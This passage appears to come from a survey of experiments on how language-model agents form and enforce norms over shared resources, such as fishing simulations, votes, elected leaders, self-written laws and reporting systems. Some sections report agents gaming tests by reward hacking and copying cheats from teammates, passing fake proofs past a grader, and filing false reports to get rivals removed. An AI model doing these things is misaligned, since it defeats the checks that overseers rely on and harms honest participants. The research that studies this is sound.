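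Results varied widely between models. Claude Haiku 4.5 emptied the lake in all five of its runs, after 2.6 months on average. GPT-5.4 Mini never lost an agent. Its groups caught exactly 70% of the sustainable total and shared it equally, as would happen if every agent took 7 tons a month. The agents apparently treated the amount they needed to survive as the limit.

These results aren't directly comparable with the 2024 ones, because the starvation line gives the agents another reason to overfish and a number they could settle on. Most of the eight models were also small or mid-sized versions, and stronger ones may do better. Still, a newer model won't necessarily manage the lake well.

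*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* points out that every GovSim agent has the same role and the same right to fish. An equal split is then the obvious answer, so GovSim shows very little about whether agents could agree on fair shares if some needed or had contributed more than others.

### Norms by proposal and vote

GovSim's instructions to its agents include exactly how fast the fish regrow and a warning about what happens if everyone overfishes. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, withheld this kind of information. Their agents chose how much effort to put into fishing and had to infer the consequences from their own experience and that of a few others. They could also give up some of their own resources to punish another agent. At the end of each round, every agent proposed a rule in ordinary language,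 the group voted, and the winning rule appeared in everyone's instructions for the next round.

Each run lasted at most 50 rounds and ended early if the stock collapsed or an agent starved. To find out what helped, Gupta and colleagues switched off the vote, the information about successful peers, or both, in groups running three different models:

| What the agents had | Average rounds survived |
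|---|---|
| A vote on the group's rule | 27.1 |
| Information about successful peers | 17.6 |
| Neither | 16.2 |

Learning from successful peers helped little on its own. In the short run, the most successful fisher may be the one that overfishes, so copying it can make overfishing worse. Groups with selfish starting beliefs sometimes did better with the vote alone than with the vote and peer learning together. The vote didn't help every model. With the vote alone, GPT-4o groups lasted 16.7 rounds, about half as long as groups running the other two models.

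The full version also produced large differences between models. Where fish regrew quickly, DeepSeek-R1 often reached the 50-round limit, while GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 usually lasted about 30 rounds. DeepSeek-R1 kept revising the group's target and cautiously raised it late in the run, but GPT-4o left its target almost unchanged. Some groups of smaller models that began with altruistic rules fished so little that an agent starved, so a group needs to revisit its rule to find out whether it is too strict or too weak.

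This is reasonable evidence that language models can agree on a useful rule without being told the sustainable limit. But the agents already had norms at the start, because Gupta and colleagues gave each one an initial belief, such as "Preserve the lake for future generations" or "Maximize your catch while the fish are abundant". These beliefs mattered less than the choice of model. Punishment was also available throughout the comparison, so we can't tell whether a voted rule would survive without it.

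### Rewards, punishments and reasoning models

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, studied enforcement directly. Seven agents running the same model played a public goods game for 15 rounds, and each received 20 tokens a round. Before contributing, each agent chose between a group with sanctions and one without. A group's contributions grew by 60% and were then shared equally among its members. Members of the group with sanctions got 20 extra tokens, which they could keep or spend on others. Each token spent either gave another member one token or took three away.

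The agents couldn't talk, and their labels changed every round, so nobody could build a reputation. These are some of the results, with those of people in an earlier experiment on which the game was based:

| Players | Average contribution out of 20 | Agents contributing 5 or less | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | – | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 0.05 |
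| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% | 0.71 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 0.60 |

The last two are reasoning models, which OpenAI trained to work through a problem at length before answering. As a group, the reasoning models contributed less and free-rode more than the other models. One o1-mini agent wrote that contributing nothing would maximise its payoff because the group had no means of enforcement. But o3-mini at medium reasoning effort never free-rode and mostly contributed about half its tokens, whatever the others did. Two of the five reasoning set-ups ran only once, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

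Every model used rewards more than punishments, unlike people. A reward in this game moves a token from one agent to another without changing the group's total, while a punishment destroys four tokens, so rewarding is sensible when nobody is free-riding. That was the case in the groups that used rewards most, so Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues may be too harsh in wondering whether the models understand deterrence. The experiment doesn't show whether those groups would have started punishing if a persistent free-rider had joined.

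The difference between reasoning models and others has since narrowed. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma and a three-player public goods game. When agents met only once, the newer models nearly always defected, whether or not they reasoned first. GPT-4o, the oldest of the six, cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

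The instructions may explain part of this. Tewolde and colleagues told each agent to maximise its own points, whereas Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave theirs no goal. An agent told to maximise its own points should defect in a one-off dilemma, so it is more useful to know whether the same agents cooperate when they can gain from it.

### Reputation and contracts

Tewolde and colleagues added several arrangements that make cooperation worthwhile for selfish agents, at least in theory. The last column shows the average payoff on a scale where 0% is what agents earn if everyone defects and 100% is what they earn if everyone cooperates:

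| Arrangement | How it works | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | Agents play once | 7% |
| Repetition | The same agents play again and see recent moves | 59% |
| Reputation | Partners change, but agents see a new partner's recent moves | 32% |
| Reputation with more history | Agents also see how the partner's earlier partners had behaved | 23% |
| Mediator | Agents may let a third party with a published plan decide for them | 70% |
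| Contract | Agents agree on payments that depend on what each one does | 80% |

Reputation did poorly, and extra history made it slightly worse. In theory, extra history should help because it lets an agent distinguish a partner that cheated from one that justifiably refused to help a cheat. Stern Judging, the rule that worked best for Smit and Santos's simulated agents, depends on that distinction. But Smit and Santos supplied the rule for judging others, while these language models had to come up with their own. The models usually defected against partners that had just defected, but they also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record, so a good reputation helped an agent very little.

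The other arrangements, repetition, mediators and contracts, worked even better when Tewolde and colleagues simulated users switching to whichever models earned most. Each then produced at least 99% of the gains from cooperation. This matters for reliability because competition removed the models that cooperated badly, whereas it usually favours models that exploit others.

None of the four games involves a resource that can run out. A contract or a mediator also binds the agents that accept it, so they don't need a norm to make them comply. The models' written reasoning mostly justified their choices by their own gain and by strategy, and almost never mentioned conforming to a social norm or disliking inequality, though such reasoning doesn't always reflect what drives a model's choice. Whether agents follow a fairness norm matters where nobody can enforce a contract, but otherwise it may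 not matter to someone who only wants them to cooperate.

### Elected leaders

Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, added elections to GovSim, mostly with groups of eight agents over six rounds. In each round, four candidates propose a policy for the lake and the other agents vote. All agents then receive the winner's policy, but each still chooses its own catch in private. Only the leader sees the true catches, which it reports to the group, accurately or not. The stock's growth is also less predictable than in GovSim, because the remaining fish multiply by a random factor between one and three.

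Each candidate has an assigned character. Altruistic candidates put the group's catch first even when this hurts them, prosocial ones want the group to do well, individualistic ones look after themselves, and competitive ones want to beat the others. Voters strongly preferred altruistic and prosocial candidates, and competitive ones often got no votes.

Across three models, groups with elections caught 55.4% more fish in total than groups without leaders, and their lakes lasted 128.6% longer. They also did better than groups with a permanent leader, on average. That average includes competitive permanent leaders, whose groups usually emptied the lake in the first round. A permanent prosocial leader was better than elections. These are the results for eight GPT-4o agents that the researchers had told to be truthful:

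| Leadership | Total catch | Rounds survived, out of 6 | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 118 | 1.9 | 0.76 |
| Elected | 179 | 4.5 | 0.79 |
| Permanent, prosocial | 221 | 5.8 | 0.97 |

Elections give a group some protection against a bad leader when it doesn't know which candidates are good, but they don't make the losing candidates take less. In groups with one candidate of each character, competitive candidates took 11.5 tons a round and altruistic ones 4.7, regardless of who held office.

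This also makes the benefit of elections hard to measure. The groups with elections included altruistic and prosocial candidates that fished lightly even when they lost, while the groups without leaders had only neutral agents. Some of the improvement may come from including these lighter fishers. A fairer comparison would use the same eight characters but hold no election.

### Laws the agents write themselves

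In Rehm's main experiment, agents could make binding laws. After the monthly discussion, any of the five agents could propose a law, written as a short computer program. A law could cap catches, set the penalty for exceeding a cap, move savings between agents or remove an agent from the game. The software tested each proposal on a copy of the lake and returned faulty ones for correction. Voters saw a one-sentence summary and a list of the law's immediate effects. If a majority approved, the law ran automatically every month until the agents repealed it.

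With automatic enforcement, no agent has to give anything up to punish an offender. This removes second-order free-riding, so the agents only have to agree on a good law.

When fish were plentiful, this seemed to help. The share of groups that got through the year without starvation rose from 52.5% (21 of 40 runs) to 75.0% (30 of 40). Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from no successful runs to four out of five, while Mistral Small 4 fell from three to one. Catches also became more equal on average.

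The improvement with laws is plausible but not yet established, because the statistical evidence is weaker than the headline suggests. Rehm matched each run with laws to a run without them that used the same model and seed. In 12 pairs only the group with laws succeeded, and in 3 only the group without them did. If laws had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about 3.5% of the time (p = .035). But this was one of six such comparisons, and correcting for that raises the p-value to .211.

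The benefit of laws disappeared when fish became scarce. In the harshest version, the lake shrinks until it can hold only 56 tons. A full lake then yields 28 tons a month, enough for four agents at 7 tons each but not for five, so the whole group can survive only by living off savings. No group without laws avoided starvation through the year, and only one in 40 with laws did.

The agents did think of laws that would have reduced the demand for fish, but they voted them down. These are the main kinds of law that groups proposed across all three levels of scarcity:

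| Type of law | Share of proposals | Share of these that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on catches | 46.6% | 35.4% |
| Welfare payments | 29.5% | 23.4% |
| Removing an agent named on the ballot | 16.9% | 1.6% |
| Removing an agent if a future condition is met | 4.5% | 7.1% |

Some of the rejected laws were badly designed. In the harshest version, agents proposed 118 laws that would have removed named members at once, and 91 of these would have removed two or more. The agents a law would remove voted for it 6% of the time, and those it would spare voted for it only 18% of the time.

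Rehm tried three ways to overcome the problem in that version. Letting one agent pass laws without a vote raised the share of groups that survived without starvation to 15%, so the vote wasn't the only obstacle. Letting the agents reason at length raised it to 27.5%, but every successful group had shrunk its membership. Giving the group a reserve of 100 tons also raised it to 27.5%, and in ten of those eleven successes all five agents survived because they passed laws to share the reserve. This last result is the best of the three for fairness, since the agents were much more willing to redistribute than to expel when they had something to redistribute.

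### How the ballot changes the vote

Laws that removed someone only under a future condition passed more often than laws with a named victim. To find out why, Rehm took one such law from an earlier run and put different versions of it to a vote, with about 2,400 ballots in all. The version that removed a named victim immediately got 8% of votes in favour, while the version that delayed the removal and listed no victim got 55%. An immediate removal that the ballot described only as "1 agent: REMOVED" got 15%, so most of the difference came from the delay.

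The voters had usually noticed the removal, and their explanations mentioned it in two-thirds of the ballots on the delayed version. When Rehm replaced the summary with the law's full source code, that share rose to 80%. Approval of both versions fell, but the delayed version was still about eight times as popular as the other.

A separate test added a single sentence to the ballot for a law that would remove one agent. Under the harshest scarcity, agents approved their own removal 91% of the time when the sentence was about duty to the community, but 2.5% of the time when it told them to follow their own interests. Support for removing another agent fell by 28 percentage points when agents were told that removal required evidence and a prior warning, but by only 10 points when they were told that the removed agent would die.

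Expelling a member is an extreme measure, and Rehm didn't run the same tests on catch limits. Even so, the results are evidence against the idea that a vote among language models will reveal a stable view of what is fair. Whoever writes the summary on the ballot could influence the outcome more than any voter.

### Forming norms or recalling them

When a group of language models settles on 10 tons each, it may have formed a norm during the run, or its members may have started with the answer. In Curvo and colleagues' runs, each GPT-4-turbo agent caught 120 tons over the year, with perfect equality and no overfishing. That is possible only if every agent took 10 tons a month from the first month, when none of them had spoken yet. These agents must have remembered the right answer or worked it out from the rules, because the group had no experience to learn from yet.

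Some evidence suggests that the answer also depends on how familiar the story is. Curvo and colleagues wrote a version of the fishing game about removing rubbish from a shared house, which they describe as mathematically equivalent to the original. Only three of 11 models lasted the year in every run of the fishing game, but eight did in the rubbish game. Agents in the rubbish game also discussed taking turns, which those in the fishing game never did. Curvo and colleagues suggest that this reflects how people usually share chores, and that the agents may work harder to avoid a loss than to secure a gain.

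Tewolde and colleagues found that models did best in the prisoner's dilemma, and suspect this may be because training text contains so much about it. Gupta and colleagues hid the payoffs partly so that models would gain less from recalling such text. They also found that models from the same company were similar in how closely their agents' norms converged, and attribute this to similar training.

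Other results are hard to explain by recall alone. Agents overfished more when their conversations were removed, which shouldn't have happened if they had arrived with a norm. GPT-4o-mini took 20 tons when left to itself, then kept to a lower limit after one discussion with DeepSeek-V3 agents. In Gupta and colleagues' experiment, groups lasted longer when agents could vote on a rule, even though the models stayed the same. Rehm's agents wrote working laws for a simulation with its own commands, and revised them when the software found faults.

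Curvo and colleagues also found little sign of cultural influence when they translated the instructions into Japanese, which they thought might encourage more concern for the group. Two of the three models lasted as long as before, and GPT-4o lasted 11 months instead of 12. This is weak evidence because no native speaker checked the translation and the models had probably seen much less Japanese than English.

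The most likely explanation is that models recall general ideas from human writing, such as quotas, rotas, fines and exile, and negotiate the details. A particular group's agreement, and its members' expectations that the others will keep it, can still form during the run. On Bicchieri's account, that is enough for a norm. People also inherit most of their norms from others, and a rule written in 1517 could still be a norm for later farmers in Törbel.

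However, recall makes a practical difference. A recalled rule spares the group a long and destructive period of trial and error, but it may fail when the resource doesn't resemble anything in the stories. One way to separate recall from learning within the group is to prevent negotiation. *Theory of Scene* uses a version of GovSim with no conversation and no warning sentence, where agents see only the stock and one another's past catches. Comparing the first month of such a game with later months would show how much restraint a model starts with and how much it learns from the others. Disguising the lake as something unfamiliar would show whether the restraint depends on the story.

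Recall can also make agreement look easier than it is. In most of these experiments, every agent in a group ran the same model. If one picks 10 tons as the fair share, the others probably will too, so they can coordinate without having learned anything about one another. Agents from different companies may not start with the same number.

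## Tests with strangers, selfish newcomers and false accusers

In most experiments so far, the agents in a group had trained together or ran the same model. Such a group can share a resource well and still fail when an outsider joins. Suppose five fishers on one lake take 10 tons each every month, while five on another lake take turns, with one landing 50 tons each month while the others rest. Both rules are fair and sustainable. If a fisher from the second lake replaces one on the first, the group lands 90 tons when the newcomer's turn comes, and the remaining 10 double to 20. Although all five have kept to a fair rule, the other four try to take 40 tons the next month and empty the lake.

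Training together also leaves gaps in what agents learn. If every agent in a group has learned to limit its use of the resource, none has practiced with an agent that doesn't, and the group's training score doesn't reflect this gap.

### Melting Pot

Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, introduced a set of games for testing agents among strangers. Researchers can train a group in one of the games for as long as they like. They then place its members, without further training, among bots they have never met. The designers train these bots to behave in particular ways, such as cleaning the river in Cleanup only while others are cleaning it. There are three kinds of test:

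- In a resident test, the trained agents outnumber the bots. This shows whether their cooperation survives a few strangers, such as free-riders who visit a group in Cleanup.
- In a visitor test, the bots outnumber the trained agents. This shows whether an agent can pick up local customs, such as taking turns at the river.
- In a universalization test, copies of one agent fill the whole game. This shows what would happen if everyone behaved as that agent does.

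Leibo and colleagues give the example of a company that makes self-driving cars. It can't know in advance whether its cars will be a small minority or most of the traffic, so the cars have to work in both cases.

Groups that divide up the work tend to do badly in the test with copies. In Hughes and colleagues' Cleanup groups, two of the five agents did the cleaning. If copies of one of the other three replaced the whole group and couldn't switch to cleaning, the river would stay dirty and no apples would grow. Leibo and colleagues saw this kind of failure in a chemistry game, where agents did well together but badly when copies of a single agent replaced the group.

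They trained agents with three algorithms, each in a selfish version and a version that shared the group's reward. Overall, the agents that shared rewards did worse among strangers. In Stag Hunt, two agents do best if both go for a stag, but one that goes for it alone gets little. With two of the algorithms, agents that shared rewards scored about as well as selfish ones when training in this game, but closer to random play in the tests. They had learned only to cooperate, so bots that defected could exploit them.

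In Cleanup, however, only agents that shared rewards did significantly better than random play. Selfish agents failed in both Cleanup and the open orchard, even when they had trained against the bots used in the test. To do well in all of these games, agents would have to cooperate with cooperators and protect themselves from everyone else. Neither selfish nor shared rewards reliably taught them to do both.

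### The contest and its winner

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 contest based on Melting Pot, in which more than 100 teams took part. The contest used four games: Cleanup, a berry-planting game like Vinitsky and colleagues', a game about claiming territory, and a prisoner's dilemma. It didn't include the orchard game, so it is better evidence about sharing work and territory than about restraint.

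In the final, agents from 23 teams faced 51 situations that the teams hadn't seen. A team's score was the average reward of its own agents, on a scale where 0 was the worst result from earlier methods and 1 was the best. Eight teams scored above 1 overall. The top two did very well in a few games and badly in others.

The winning team wrote a separate program for each game, so its agents hadn't learned anything. In Cleanup, its agents first lined up along a wall. After 35 steps, the two nearest the water began to clean and the others picked apples. A cleaner left the river after seeing no dirt for 20 steps, or once it had seen enough other players in the water. This division of labour is workable, but it leaves the cleaning to strangers as soon as enough of them take it up.

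Other behaviour in the contest was more openly exploitative. In one Cleanup test, the bots started cleaning when they saw a visiting agent clean. The visitors lined up to recognise one another, cleaned until the bots joined in, and then switched to eating apples. In the territory game, two agents from the same team killed the only stranger and divided the land between them. Another team planned for its agents to recognise one another by turning blue, an unpopular colour in the berry game, but mixed up the codes for red and blue and noticed only on the last day.

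Trivedi and colleagues found that high-scoring teams often left the strangers with low rewards, especially when the teams had written their agents' rules by hand. The scoring encouraged this because it counted only the team's own agents. A group can cooperate well internally without having any norm about how to treat outsiders.

Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, reanalysed the results by the kind of cooperation each situation called for, such as returning favours or following a convention. Higher-scoring entries did especially well in situations that called for none of these skills, and some lower-scoring entries were better at returning favours and following conventions. The estimates are rough because some skills mattered in only a few situations. The same situations called for both sanctioning and teaching, so the analysis can't show whether any entries were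 good at sanctioning.

Trivedi and colleagues concluded that future contests should rank teams game by game and count the strangers' rewards. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) presents a successor contest for language-model agents, which again tests whether they keep cooperating with unfamiliar partners. *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025) continues the work on trained agents, using six of the Melting Pot games, including Cleanup, to train agents that adapt to unfamiliar teammates and opponents.

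An agent that did well in all of Melting Pot's tests might still fail on a different resource. *Melting Pot 2.0* explains that the tests assume agents already know the game's physical world, and change only the other players.

### A selfish newcomer on the lake

Piatti and colleagues tested GovSim groups with a newcomer. Four GPT-4o agents had three months to settle on a way of sharing the resource. A fifth then joined, with instructions to maximise its own profit and no concern for the others' welfare. It knew nothing of what the group had done or agreed. The table compares 15 such runs with those of the ordinary GPT-4o groups:

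| Measure | Ordinary groups | Groups with a newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that lasted the year | 53.3% | 33.3% |
| Average months survived | 9.3 | 6.6 |
| Efficiency | 55.0% | 31.3% |
| Equality, out of 100 | 94.4 | 71.7 |
| Actions counted as overuse | 10.8% | 15.7% |

Survival fell from eight successful runs out of 15 to five, which is weak evidence that the newcomer had an effect. If it had none, a gap at least that large would occur by chance nearly half the time. But every measure got worse, and equality fell by much more than the margin of error on the original score.

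Part of that drop comes from the design of the test, because the newcomer misses three months of fishing. If every agent took 10 tons in each month it was present, equality would be 96 in a full-year run and 91 in a six-month run. The rest of the drop presumably comes from the newcomer's greed or the group's response to it.

In some runs, the group got the newcomer to take less. Piatti and colleagues show one in which the newcomer took a large amount in its first month, month 4, then took less in the following months after the original members explained their limit in the monthly discussions. The group could not fine or expel anyone, so it could only use persuasion. Something similar happened when Curvo and colleagues put one GPT-4o-mini agent among four DeepSeek-V3 agents.

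Persuasion probably worked because overfishing would also have hurt the newcomer, which had most of the year ahead of it. Nobody had told the newcomer about the limit, so it may also have started out ignorant as well as greedy. The test doesn't separate ignorance from greed, but researchers could do so by sending in a selfish newcomer that knows the group's history and, in other runs, an unselfish one that doesn't. Talk alone seems unlikely to stop an agent that fully understands the rule and plans to leave next month.

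### When agents can report one another

In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) gave agents a stronger tool: any agent could report another for breaking the rules. The simplest system immediately removed the reported agent, which then earned nothing more.

They tried this in three simulations of 15 rounds each. In one, agents marketed products on social media, and in another they ran competing chatbot services. The third was a fishery based on GovSim, in which 4 to 20 agents shared a lake that started with 3,000 fish. The fishery's rules came from a United Nations code of conduct and required sustainable fishing and honest reporting.

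Half the agents in each group were misaligned. Some were models the researchers had fine-tuned on bad advice and insecure code, neither of which was related to any of the simulations. Others had instructions in their prompts to win at all costs, in some cases with encouragement to misuse the reports.

In the marketing and chatbot simulations, the fine-tuned, misaligned agents broke the rules and also accused compliant rivals so often that the system removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones. Students in Athens and Muscat also punished cooperators in Herrmann and colleagues' experiment, but the misaligned agents had a simpler motive, because every rival removed left more customers for the rest.

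In the fishery, the fine-tuned agents' reports were mostly accurate. Ye and Steinhardt argue that this is because overfishing by others reduces everyone's future catch, so even a misaligned agent benefits from having overfishers removed. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because removing a compliant fisher would also leave more fish for the others. It also didn't hold for agents whose prompts told them to win at all costs, which made so many false reports that the simplest system removed most of the fishers within three rounds.

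### Making reports trustworthy

Ye and Steinhardt then compared four more careful systems with the simplest one, which they call Naive:

- **Checked.** A small language model reads the accused agent's recent actions and the reason for the report. The system removes the accused only if the model finds a clear violation. Every report requires a check, though, and an agent whose report fails can try again next round at no cost.
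- **Backfire.** If the check fails, the system removes the agent that made the report. This deters false reports but treats an honest mistake as harshly as a deliberate lie.
- **RepVote.** Each agent has a reputation based on its past reports. A report from an agent with a poor reputation isn't enough to trigger a check by itself.
- **EscRepVote.** This works like RepVote, but each false report lowers an agent's reputation more than the one before.

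In RepVote, an agent with *v* reports that passed the check and *f* that failed has the reputation

ρ = (2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *f*)

A new agent starts with a reputation of 2/3. When an agent reports another, the system adds the reporter's reputation to a running total against the accused and runs a check when the total reaches 2/3, so a single report from a new agent is enough. After one failed report, a new agent's reputation falls to 1/2, so its next report triggers a check only if another agent has accused the same target. After each check, the system updates the reputation of every agent that contributed to the total and resets the total to zero.

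The weakness of RepVote is that an agent can offset false reports with accurate ones. If half its reports are false, its reputation settles at about 1/2 however many it makes. Multiplying the penalty for each false report by a constant *k* lowers that level but doesn't remove it. EscRepVote therefore charges *k* for the first false report, 2*k* for the second, 3*k* for the third and so on:

ρ = (2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + *k*(1 + 2 + … + *f*))

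With *k* set to 3, an agent that makes equal numbers of accurate and false reports would have these reputations:

| Reports made, half of them false | RepVote | Triple penalty for every false report | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 6 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| 20 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.07 |

By the twentieth report, it would take ten agents like this one to trigger one check. The idea resembles the graduated sanctions Ostrom found in long-lived communities.

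Mistakes also never expire under this formula, which would be a problem over longer periods. An honest agent that is wrong once in every ten reports would have a reputation of 0.73 after 10 reports but only 0.36 after 100, and would eventually have almost no influence. Fifteen rounds are probably too few for this to matter much. A permanent system would need to let old mistakes expire. Like graduated sanctions, it would also need agents to have lasting identities.

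### How well the remedies worked

A good system removes violators and leaves compliant agents alone. Ye and Steinhardt plot the share of violators removed against the share of compliant agents removed as the rounds pass. They divide the area under this curve by the area under the line that random removal would produce over the same range, so a score of 1 is no better than chance. If a system steadily removes violators at three times the rate of compliant agents, until 60% of violators and 20% of compliant agents are gone, it scores 3.

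They ran each system eight times in 12 settings, which combined the three simulations with four kinds of misaligned agent. These are the scores for the fishery with three of those kinds, and each system's lowest score in any of the 12 settings:

| System | Fishery, fine-tuned | Fishery, told to win at all costs | Fishery, told to misuse reports | Lowest of all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 3.14 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
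| Checked | 3.76 | 1.24 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Backfire | 4.23 | 1.62 | 2.45 | 0.72 |
| RepVote | 7.65 | 1.25 | 1.56 | 1.25 |
| EscRepVote | 4.47 | 1.91 | 2.23 | 1.77 |

EscRepVote ranked first or second in 11 of the 12 settings. It came first in only four, but it was the only system that never did badly, which matters more if the designer doesn't know what kind of agents will join. Backfire did extremely well against agents that made many false reports, because those agents soon got themselves removed, but it did worse than chance against fine-tuned agents in the chatbot simulation.

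These results favor using reports for enforcement, with two reservations. In the fishery, EscRepVote scored only about 2 against agents with hostile prompts, so it still removed a fair number of compliant fishers along with the violators. The score also doesn't measure how many violators remain. A system that removes 3% of violators and 1% of compliant fishers would also score 3, but most of the overfishing would continue.

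The checks depend on language models too. Ye and Steinhardt used a larger model to decide which agents had really broken the rules, and it agreed with a more expensive judge on 81–89% of agents. They acknowledge that a clever adversary might try to fool the small model that checks reports, but they didn't test this.

Reporting avoids some of the second-order free-riding that weakens punishment between equals, because the platform carries out the removals. But Ye and Steinhardt took the rules from existing policies rather than having the agents develop them, so the experiment shows how to enforce a norm that somebody has already written down.

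### Cheating that spreads

A violation can also do damage by changing what other agents do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this with programming tasks. Each task included a faulty test that correct code always failed. An agent could submit honest code and fail, report the faulty test, or write code designed to pass it anyway, a form of reward hacking that its instructions forbade.

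Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Agents in teams could open a record of their teammates' code, which showed whether software had accepted or rejected each submission. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. These figures come from one OpenAI model, but the effect appeared in every OpenAI model that Vaid tested and in two open models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. An agent's susceptibility therefore depends a lot on its model.

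Agents often copied a cheat even when it was marked as rejected. In one experiment, copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat. In another, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw them also cheated.

Vaid offers two explanations. An accepted cheat may act as permission, which is how the agents often justified themselves in their written reasoning. It also shows agents how to cheat, because they can see code that passes a test they can't pass honestly. A fisher doesn't need to see anyone else overfish to know how to do it, so only the effect of permission should carry over to the lake. Overfishing may therefore spread less readily than these cheats.

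The permission effect is still worrying because norms depend on what agents expect others to do and approve of. If a public record lists a 20-ton catch and nobody objects, other fishers may conclude that the limit no longer applies. Vinitsky and colleagues' agents learned in a similar way, from a public record that counted every failure to punish as approval.

Vaid also ran 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the code of six neighbours. No code was labelled as accepted. One agent in each network always cheated, and 64 always submitted honest code. The share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The habit was not permanent, since none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem.

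Honest agents made up a quarter of the network, but their example did not stop cheating from spreading and may even have encouraged it. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the test, while none did when the record was empty. A fisher who sees that the restrained members of the group are always the poorest might likewise decide to take more.

Honest agents had more effect when they spoke up. In the networks, cheating reached 12% after three rounds when they warned that the test was faulty, compared with 30% when they did not. After one warning in a team's chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one that the record already marked as accepted. With a single unlabelled cheat in view, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after two.

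Warnings have limited use when nobody can act on them. tbreak, a technology news site, describes a 2026 experiment with 100 agents in which one agent found a way to get fake proofs past an automatic grader. The group had solved 37 problems honestly. Once the trick reached the group's shared library, agents used it to pass the other 34 in 27 minutes. About 24% of the agents objected by auditing the fakes, warning others, filing complaints or refusing to take part, but they had no way to stop the cheating.

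The spread of bad behaviour is harder to measure in a real group of agents than in Vaid's experiments. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses a case in which agents apparently picked up exploits from a shared message board. Agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so those that read it may have been unusually easy to influence. Vaid avoided this problem by controlling what each agent saw.

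### Conventions and committed minorities

A minority can also change a group's behaviour by refusing to adapt to it. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had language-model agents meet in pairs and choose a name from a list. They gained if they chose the same name and lost if they didn't. Each agent remembered only its own recent encounters, yet whole populations settled on one name. When the researchers added enough agents that always chose a different name, the rest of the population switched to it. The number needed depended on the model and on the name the group had started with.

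Names are arbitrary, so an agent has no reason to keep using an old one once everyone else has switched. A limit on catches is different because each fisher is tempted to exceed it. A minority that overfishes should therefore need fewer members to change the group's behaviour than one that tries to restore restraint.

But the same process could help a group escape from a bad norm. In the study by Vinitsky and colleagues, some groups settled on planting blue berries, which none of their members preferred. A few agents that kept planting red might have changed that. A group that no minority can influence would keep whatever rule it found first.

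### What better design has and hasn't fixed

Better design has done the most to reduce false accusations and the first instance of cheating. Much of the early cheating in Vaid's teams came from one sentence in their instructions, which told agents that the record would mark code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. When the record was empty, 30 of 68 agents working alone with that sentence cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams without it. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it also passes hidden tests. For a fishery, this would mean checking a catch against the limit before the public record shows it as legitimate.

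Design has helped less once other agents have seen a violation. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the record would stop other agents from copying them. That might work for code, but hiding violations in a fishery would also hide evidence that its members need to enforce the limit.

Researchers have made even less progress against groups that cooperate among themselves at the expense of strangers. A contest could penalise this behaviour by counting the strangers' rewards, but someone would still have to train agents that avoid it. When agents share a real resource, there may be nobody tracking how outsiders fare.

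Among the shared-resource experiments here, only GovSim's newcomer test began with a rule the agents had worked out themselves, and they could enforce it only by talking. Ye and Steinhardt's fishers had effective enforcement but took their rules from a written code. An experiment could combine the two by giving a GovSim group a system like EscRepVote before the newcomer arrives. The model that checks reports would then need access to the group's agreement, parts of which might exist only in the members' separate notes.

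## AI systems already drawing on shared resources

Several kinds of AI system already share limited resources with other users, and researchers have measured three of these resources reasonably well: the capacity of websites, the feed of a social network for AI agents, and the time of people who maintain open-source software. None of them behaves quite like the lake. For example, a web server recovers as soon as the requests stop, and a page remains after someone reads it. But in all three cases, each user gains by taking more, while most of the harm falls on others. Nobody built these settings to test whether a norm would emerge.

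### Crawlers and the websites they load

A crawler is a program that fetches web pages automatically. Site owners can use a text file called robots.txt to list the pages each crawler may read. Nothing enforces the file, so a crawler can fetch pages without checking it. The arrangement works only as a norm that operators follow and expect others to follow.

Search engines have traditionally sent visitors to the websites they crawl, but AI companies' crawlers send far fewer for each page they fetch. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) cites mid-2025 data from Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites. Google's search crawler fetched about 14 pages for every visitor it sent to a site, while OpenAI's crawler fetched 1,700 and Anthropic's 73,000. Ostrom's principles recommend matching benefits to contributions, which the exchange with search engines roughly did, but the exchange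 with AI crawlers doesn't.

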